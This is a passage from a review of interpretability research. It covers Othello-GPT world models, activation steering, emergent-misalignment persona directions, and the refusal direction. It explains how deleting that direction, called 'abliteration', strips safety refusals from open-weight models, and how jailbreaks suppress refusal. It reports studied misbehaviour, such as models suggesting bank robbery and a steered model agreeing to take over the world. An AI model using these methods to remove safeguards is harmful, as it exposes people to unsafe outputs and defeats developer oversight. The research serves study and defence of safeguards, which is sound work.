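Others soon reproduced the linear result. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report for the University of Chicago's XLab, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the probes and used them to make nearly perfect edits. In *othello gpt 0*, the blogger alfredclwong (2025) trained a new network on a 6-by-6 board. It predicted legal moves 99.97 percent of the time, and linear probes again suggested a representation of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

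These results all used random games. The version that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 human games did much worse. Its top move was illegal about 5 percent of the time, and non-linear probes misread at least 9.4 percent of its squares. Networks may learn an accurate board model only from huge, artificial datasets.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The paper lists Adam Karvonen's affiliation as "Independent". He trained the smaller of his two networks in 72 hours on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, and the larger in 38 hours on four of them.

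The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. A linear probe that labeled pieces "mine" and "theirs" identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained network. To test whether this board representation affected the network's moves, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the written record of the game. The network's next moves were then legal on a board without the piece 92 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent without the edit. The edit also made the network's representation of some other pawns less distinct.

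Human games also contain information about player skill, which random games lack. A linear probe distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for skill raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. In normal games the rate rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Karvonen attributes the larger gain to the network predicting a bad player's moves after a random opening, which the edit partly undoes.

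The chess result is some of the best independent work in this area. It extended the finding to a harder game with more realistic data, and its interventions showed that the network uses its internal model of the board.

### Many local rules instead of one procedure

None of these experiments explains how the network works out the board. A transformer can't update the board after every move, as a programmer would, because that would take about one layer per move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and the linear probes were already highly accurate by layer 4.

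Karvonen and other members of a MATS team that Nanda mentored in the summer of 2024 found that the network seems to rely on many local rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but B4 or C4 might hold one of the player's own discs, and other neurons correct the mistake in later layers. The neuron doesn't detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

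The team found a similar arrangement in the later layers, where the network turns the board into legal moves. They identified 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly when one of a few line patterns makes a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers covered about 75 percent of the 1,036 patterns that matter in the game. Switching off one such neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percent, so no single neuron is very important. The team could not rule out that the network also contains a more general procedure.

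Othello-GPT relies less on its board model late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network had often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could be read. Any empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a shortcut can work well. But editing the board model still changed the network's predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network appears to use both shortcuts and the board model.

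### Does this count as a world model?

The disagreement over Othello-GPT is now mostly about what should count as a "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a fairly modest definition. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to read a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. No equally simple function may be able to read the same state from the input, because then the network did not have to compute it, or from the output, because then the task itself requires the representation. Finally, changing the state in the activations must change the output as expected.

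Othello-GPT's record of who owns each disc meets these conditions, but its record of which squares are occupied doesn't, because that can be calculated directly from the list of moves with a weighted sum. The definition doesn't require the network to use the board for everything, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle shortcuts.

Others think a world model should show up in behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether the two original Othello networks predict the same next moves after different openings that reach the same board, and whether they tell different boards apart. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests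 and broke down as soon as they forced it to do the same.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test of whether a network uses the board when it learns something new. They trained their own 12-layer transformer on Othello games. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other games. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the results with those of a network that had never seen Othello. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

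They also tried three ordinary questions about the board. The table shows both sets of results.

| Test | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for the same board | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different answers for different boards | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% correct | 75.4% correct |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 96.5% correct | 85.5% correct |
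| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 99.6% correct | 96.7% correct |

In the random-label test, training on Othello didn't help, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to confuse different boards with the same legal moves, scoring 0.458 on those pairs and 0.625 on other pairs. They conclude that the network learns enough of the board to predict legal moves but doesn't use the whole board as a basis for new tasks.

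This is a fair criticism of strong claims about world models, but it doesn't undo the earlier findings. The random-label test used only 210 openings of ten moves each, on a different network from the one Li and colleagues had studied. Results on the ordinary questions also show that what the network learned from Othello is useful for other tasks that depend on the board. A network can store the state of all 64 squares without treating each complete board as a single unit, which would help it learn random labels.

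Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. They found very similar structure across models, with an accuracy of up to 99 percent even without matched examples. They call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. Similarity across models does show that the structure is not an accident of one network, but it can't show that the models' predictions depend on that structure. The interventions remain better evidence for that.

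The evidence supports the claim that a transformer can learn to compute the state of a simple world from sequences alone, store it along directions and use it to make predictions. It contradicts the claim that the representation is essentially non-linear, and the board does not fully explain what the network does. It is unclear how much of this carries over to language. Nanda pointed out that tracking the board takes up about 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. That is worthwhile for a network with only one task, but a language model has many other uses for the space and can often get by with shortcuts that need less of it.

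### What academia took from it

University researchers use Othello-GPT as an example and a test bed. *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls it the cleanest demonstration that language models contain world models, and cites the linear result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to argue that a network can keep track of a changing situation. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the approach to games of chance such as poker, and *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that must learn several world models at once. Researchers also use board games to test sparse autoencoders, because they know in advance which features a good autoencoder should find.

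*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) argues that tasks like Othello and chess are too complex to show which statistical patterns in the data lead a network to a particular representation, so it studies much simpler walks on a grid.

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified claim that language models understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to make predictions, but argues that calling this representation a world model adds no further evidence of understanding.

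## Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations

Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board by adding a direction to its activations. Doing the same to a language model can change the subject, tone or attitude of what it writes. Researchers call the added direction, multiplied by some strength, a steering vector. Steering changes neither the model's parameters nor its prompt. Two of the best-known versions of steering have ties to MATS.

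### Activation addition

Early steering vectors were slow to find. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small version of GPT-2 and ran a separate gradient descent search for each sentence to find the vector that made the model most likely to write it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the search with a subtraction, a technique they named activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They then added the difference to the stream while the model processed a new prompt:

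h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋),

where h is the new prompt's activation, h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two contrasting prompts, and c is the strength. With this vector, a larger GPT-2 model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team disclosed that it printed the most compelling of the first three attempts.

A wedding vector added at the best layer made the model write about weddings more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent without it. When Llama 3 8B continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 42 to 67 percent but made the text noticeably less fluent. Two older methods were better at turning positive reviews negative. The wedding vector had almost no effect on a test of general knowledge.

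The paper lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers, and the other five authors' affiliations are a university, research organisations, MATS and Anthropic. MATS names Thiergart, Udell and Mini as its fellows on the project.

Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time, so steering would very probably exist today without the MATS work. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, located attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements and shifted those activations towards the true side. Four of the team had worked on the original Othello study. A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, applied related techniques to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. That team included people from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, several universities and EleutherAI.

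### Contrastive activation addition

A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. The steering vector is

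v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)],

where N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the two answers, and a is the residual stream at the answer letter in a chosen layer. Researchers call this method difference in means, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's. To steer, the team added αv at every token after the user's prompt, with α as the strength.

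Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two sycophantic answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and their honest counterparts give (0, 2) and (2, 2). The group averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v, their difference, is (3, 0). At strength 1, a new activation of (1, 5) becomes (4, 5), and at strength −1 it becomes (−2, 5). The second number stays the same because its average was the same in both groups.

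The researcher has to choose which layer to add the vector at and how strong to make it. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Large strengths made the models' writing worse, so they used small ones.

They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The score was the average probability the model gave to the answer that matched the behaviour. In the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes from developers, raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.45. Adding the survival-instinct vector raised its score from 0.35 to 0.63, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered its score, from 0.63 to 0.60. For most behaviours, combining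 a vector with a system prompt had more effect than the prompt alone.

The team reported little damage to general ability. On a two-option version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the unsteered model scored 0.63 and the steered versions scored 0.57 to 0.65. The lowest score came from subtracting the hallucination vector. Since guessing would score 0.5, that drop removed nearly half of the model's lead over chance.

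Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Alex Turner, a co-author, points out in a blog post that using the vector adds no computation when the model runs, because it can be combined with a constant that the network already adds.

According to MATS's page on Nina Panickssery, the work grew out of its summer 2023 programme and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a major language-processing conference. Panickssery, whose surname was then Rimsky, joined Anthropic after the programme. The paper lists her under Anthropic, so its affiliations understate the programme's role.

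### When steering fails or backfires

Averages can hide how often steering fails on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues, mostly at University College London, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets and two open-weight models. For each question, they measured the gap between the scores of the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, a slope near zero means it has little or no effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the model towards the opposite answer. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

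Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A" instead of "B", or "Yes" instead of "No", even though the team had balanced these options in the data. Datasets that were hard to steer on one model also tended to be hard on the other. Vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but less well when the new prompt altered how the unsteered model behaved. This limitation matters because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

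*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the pair differences point in similar directions. In the example above, the differences are (3, −1) and (3, 1), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their average, where 1 means the same direction. If they had been (1, 3) and (1, −3), each would have a similarity of only 0.32 with their average, (1, 0). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tries to predict whether steering will succeed from how well the positive and negative activations separate.

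Adding a fixed vector also shifts every activation by the same amount, however much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Adding (3, 0) moves an activation at (1, 5) to (4, 5), but moves one already at (4, 5) to (7, 5).

### AxBench: steering against prompting

A simple alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, compared the two in *AxBench* (2025), using 500 concepts and two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The team combined these with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

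They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
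| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset, and LoRA is a form of it that takes little compute. ReFT-r1 learns a direction that can be used for both steering and detection.

Difference in means was therefore among the best methods for detecting concepts but a poor way to control a model. Prompting also scored much higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while difference in means did not improve. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. These labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so AxBench is less informative about traits such as sycophancy. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score in *Steering LLMs?* by using supervision to select and label the features.

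Panickssery and colleagues had found that steering could add to the effect of a system prompt, but they acknowledged that better prompts might exist. How steering compares with prompting also depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering was over 60 points better than prompting at producing hallucination, and also did better on power-seeking and sycophancy. It did 40 to 60 points worse at making a model play a doctor or Marie Curie. Steering may do better on bad behaviours because chat models resist prompts that ask for them, and a steering vector bypasses some of that resistance.

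### Directions for emergent misalignment

Researchers soon used steering to study how models acquire bad traits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Broad misbehavior caused by narrow harmful training is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues used difference in means, subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made a normal model misbehave, and removing it from many misaligned models made them behave better. The misaligned models therefore shared a direction, even though they were trained differently.

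Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion at about the same time using a sparse autoencoder. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The team compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after training, then steered with the 1,000 most promising. Of the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly, the top one, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

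The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. But the team already knew what misbehaviour to look for when they chose the feature, which made their task easier than a real audit.

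The OpenAI team cites Turner and colleagues for its steering step and nostalgebraist for its method of interpreting features by listing their closest vocabulary tokens.

Later work supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of responses and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant directions exist before the harmful training.

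In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the network behind the shared direction. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked the attention heads in each by how far they moved activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of every copy. Replacing each copy's top five with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 39 to 23 percent for medicine, 51 to 13 percent for finance and 42 to 11 percent for sports. Replacing random heads had much less effect, but the test used only nine prompts.

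Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment by training on about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues also saw misalignment reverse quickly in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), but most of that effect disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways. A single direction probably can't explain all of these differences.

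### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues extended the approach to character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It averages the activations from responses with the trait and from responses without it, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. Arditi also worked on the refusal direction, which the next section covers.

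Developers can monitor a model by measuring its activations along this vector, which shows how strongly the trait is present. They can also suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model writes.

Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. Suppose training on flattering answers would push an activation from (1, 5) to (4, 5). If the developer adds (3, 0) during training, the activation is already at (4, 5), so training should change the parameters less. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the activation returns to about (1, 5).

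Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained the models on data that brought out sycophancy or hallucination in at least 89 percent of responses. Steering at the highest strength only partly prevented these traits. Hallucination still appeared in 70 to 95 percent of responses and sycophancy in 28 to 76 percent. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within each series of tests.

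Steering had a larger effect on refusals. In one benchmark, it cut the success rate of harmful requests against the hallucination-trained models from 61–91 percent to 4–22 percent. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed between benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 8. Each result came from a single training run, but they show why a test of general ability isn't enough to establish that steering is safe.

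### How researchers use steering in 2026

Much of the 2026 work uses steering to test explanations of a model's behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), for example, takes a direction from a misaligned model and adds it to an aligned one, then compares the effect with that of fine-tuning parts of the network.

These experiments also show that a direction's meaning can depend on context. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), adding a vector raised a model's rating for evil from 3.1 to 4.9 when the prompt gave the model an evil persona, but left the rating at about 1 under its normal assistant persona. The vector seems to strengthen whichever persona is active, so a researcher who tested it only under the evil persona could wrongly conclude that it represents evil.

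Steering is less dependable for improving a model's answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used Chen and colleagues' sycophancy vector to make a model challenge users more often when a challenge was warranted, but the rate rose only from 16 to 20 percent. A vector built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39 percent, but unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1 to 5 percent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause the misalignment that researchers want to prevent.

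Some researchers now apply the same contrast to a model's parameters instead of its activations. Fierro (a MATS fellow) and Roger train one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract one set of parameter changes from the other. Adding the difference to a model's parameters, or subtracting it, changes the model permanently. They have used this method to reduce sycophancy.

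## The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and one of the most widely used results to come out of MATS concerns how the models do this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether it refuses. When they deleted this direction, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

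### A failed search for a circuit

The project began as a search for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in SPAR, a mentored research programme, with guidance from Nina Rimsky (now Panickssery). The work continued in Neel Nanda's MATS stream in the winter of 2023–24, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. The team used activation patching and related methods to look for the neurons and attention heads responsible for refusals. They announced their result on 27 April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, where they reported finding the rough outline of a circuit but learning little from it.

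They then tried the hypothesis that many kinds of harmful request produce the same signal inside the model, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is present. Nanda remembers this as a fallback idea that Arditi came up with from his partial results. In the post, the team also suggests why the circuit search went badly. Fine-tuning seems to adjust circuits that a model already has, and the team believed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, so there may have been no separate refusal circuit to find.

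### Switching refusal off and on

The team found the direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful instructions and its mean activations on harmless ones. This gave one candidate per layer, and the team kept the one that worked best on a separate set of harmful instructions.

Deleting a direction removes all of an activation's component along it, while subtracting a steering vector removes a fixed amount. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (7, 5). Subtracting (3, 0) gives (1, 5) and (4, 5), which leaves some of the refusal signal in both, and more in the second. Deletion gives (0, 5) both times. Nanda said the team had found it hard to get past refusals by steering but succeeded with deletion.

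They tested deletion on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, such as fraud and malware. They checked each reply for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe, because a model might stop apologising and still give no harmful answer. In the opposite test, they took 128 harmless instructions and raised the activation along the direction to its average on harmful ones. The tests show that the models need this direction to refuse and that raising it is enough to make them refuse.

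The models' other abilities barely changed, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When another team repeated the deletion on Gemma 2 9B, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

Arditi and colleagues also showed that editing the model's parameters makes the change permanent, with no further training. The result is an ordinary model file that no longer refuses. Making the edit requires access to the parameters, so it doesn't threaten a commercial model that users can reach only through a website.

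Nanda described the project as a test of interpretability, not as safety work. He reasoned that if the team really understood something about refusal, they should be able to do something practical with it. One commenter objected that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so the result was no evidence that interpretability is useful. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the result is still good evidence that the team's account of refusal was partly right, because a wrong account would be unlikely to predict both effects in 13 models.

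### Who had the idea first

Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, two of the researchers behind *Representation Engineering*, soon complained about the post. They wrote that a section of their 2023 paper "shows exactly this" and that their demo already made a model comply by subtracting a harmfulness direction. Zou added that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments would normally count as misconduct, though he acknowledged that blog posts have looser norms.

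Arditi's team replied that they had read the section and that it covered strengthening refusals, not bypassing them. They apologised for posting without a discussion of related work and added one the next day. Nanda agreed to cite the earlier paper. Hendrycks later wrote that he didn't consider the omission a big deal in what he saw as a rough draft.

Rimsky had subtracted a refusal vector from a model's activations even earlier, in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a post from the summer 2023 MATS programme. The model, Llama 2 7B Chat, then offered views on political parties and said yes when asked whether it wanted to take over the world. But much of its text was repetitive or confused, and Rimsky later wrote that this version of the method damaged coherence too much to be useful.

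During the dispute, Rimsky listed what she saw as the new contributions of Arditi's team. They had removed refusal almost completely with much less damage, used deletion instead of a fixed vector, tested many models and turned the result into a parameter edit. Zou disputed much of this, writing that his team's models had also stayed coherent and that his team had edited parameters too. Rimsky was not neutral, since she had guided the first phase of Arditi's project and became a co-author of the paper. The parameter edits do clearly differ, though, because Zou's team used fine-tuning and Arditi's needed no training.

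The idea that a direction can influence refusal therefore predates April 2024. The new result was reliably removing refusal across many models. Nanda himself says he often meets people who wrongly believe the paper introduced steering vectors.

### One direction or several

A model may have several directions that each affect refusal, so the deletion experiments can't establish that refusal depends on only one, though the paper's title is easy to read that way.

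Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more. They were mostly at the Technical University of Munich, with co-authors and funding from Google Research. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that raise refusals when added, remove them when deleted and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is every combination

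r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are perpendicular directions. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does everything between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), the cone has two dimensions. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When the team deleted one early in the network, the value measured along the other changed in later layers, because those layers compute new values from the altered activations. They therefore required that deleting either direction leave the value along the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal far better than random ones did. Deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting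 any one, which suggests that they act on different parts of the mechanism. However, the team optimised every direction towards the same target replies, generated with the original method, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms they found are.

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Northeastern and Stanford found that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. When they steered models along the harmfulness direction, the models began to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing the models' judgement of the request. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, the harmfulness signal appears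 at the instruction and the refusal signal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might therefore detect an attack that the model fails to refuse.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A request can be too vague, need abilities that a language model lacks, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

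Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, each direction raised the refusal rate from 50 percent to at least 92 percent on harmful prompts and at least 93 percent on harmless ones. But the refusals were worded differently. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it wasn't human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

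When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds. Directions computed from a single kind of refusal mostly transferred poorly to a broad set of harmful prompts. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 70 to 87 percent of refusals on that set, depending on the model. Using sparse autoencoders, the team found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds and a larger number specific to a few. The mixed direction presumably captures more of the shared features.

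Joad and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Connor Kissane, Nanda and others that models already refuse a substantial number of requests before chat training. Refusal directions taken from the chat models transfer to the versions from before chat training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits, but it contradicts the original post's assumption that refusal first appears during fine-tuning.

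*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extended the Arditi team's result to Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention layers. A refusal direction taken from a transformer still worked in Mamba after a rotation to line up the two models' activations, and deleting it made the Mamba model comply with harmful requests.

In the open-weight chat models that researchers have tested, one well-chosen direction is usually enough to switch most safety refusals off or on. However, the model's decision to refuse does not depend on that direction alone, because other directions also control refusal and the model represents harm separately from refusal.

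### Defences built on the direction

In a retrospective from around the end of 2025, Nanda wrote that the paper had inspired at least some research inside all of the frontier labs. The clearest published example is from Meta. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared four kinds of jailbreak, including nonsense text appended to a request and prompts that another model rewrites until one succeeds. All four shifted the model's activations away from the refusal direction. When the team restored activation along that direction to its normal level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

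They used this to build a defence called ReFAT. During fine-tuning, they delete the refusal direction on some harmful examples and still train the model to refuse, so that it learns to recognise harm without relying on that direction alone. The table shows how often three models gave harmful replies when the team deleted the direction.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
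| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

ReFAT also lowered the success rate of the appended-text attack on Llama 3 8B from 27.1 to 13.3 percent, and general ability hardly changed. It needed only about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary refusal training, while an older method that simulates attacks during training took roughly 1,700 times as much computation as ReFAT. Some attacks still worked, often by pushing the model into Italian or slang, which the instructions used to compute the direction did not cover. The findings of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also use a direction that the training never deleted.

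Two defences respond to the newer findings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to have several refusal directions, so that any one can still cause a refusal after an attacker suppresses the others. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

Researchers also use the direction for measurement. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares it with newer models' activations on questions about hazardous knowledge to study why a model may answer a multiple-choice version of a question it would otherwise refuse.

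### Modified models and the question of harm

Outside of research, people used the finding mainly to remove models' safeguards. Hobbyists adapted the method, called it "abliteration" and shared the modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. In his retrospective, Nanda counted about 5,000 models there with "abliterated" in the name, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads.

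*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted repositories associated with any method of removing safeguards and found 12,360 on Hugging Face. About two-thirds were compressed copies of other models and 3,471 were original modified models, so Nanda's 5,000 probably includes many copies too. The study also found 1,643 applications that build in, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed.

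The team had considered the risk before publishing. They argued in their post that it was already well known that cheap fine-tuning could undo safety training, and that the companies had released versions of the same models without safety training. Nanda also assumed that anyone who wanted such a model would fine-tune one. He now says he was wrong, because there was real demand for an easier method. He thinks the technique spread because it was cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

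Nanda still concludes that publishing did little harm, because jailbroken open models would have been available either way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, offers some support for this. It found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, so the growth began a year before the refusal post. But the study counts very broadly, and its most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary general-purpose model. The growth also continued for almost a year after the post, and neither study shows how much of it came from the new method. Nanda's claim that such models would exist anyway is well supported, but it is more of a guess that the paper made no big difference, particularly for people who lacked the money or skill to fine-tune a model.

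Nanda had hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether that led to any change. In its November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the safeguards for open-weight models as immature. One of the more promising approaches it mentions is filtering harmful topics out of the training data. Deleting a refusal direction can't recover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned.

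## The origin of sparse autoencoders for language models

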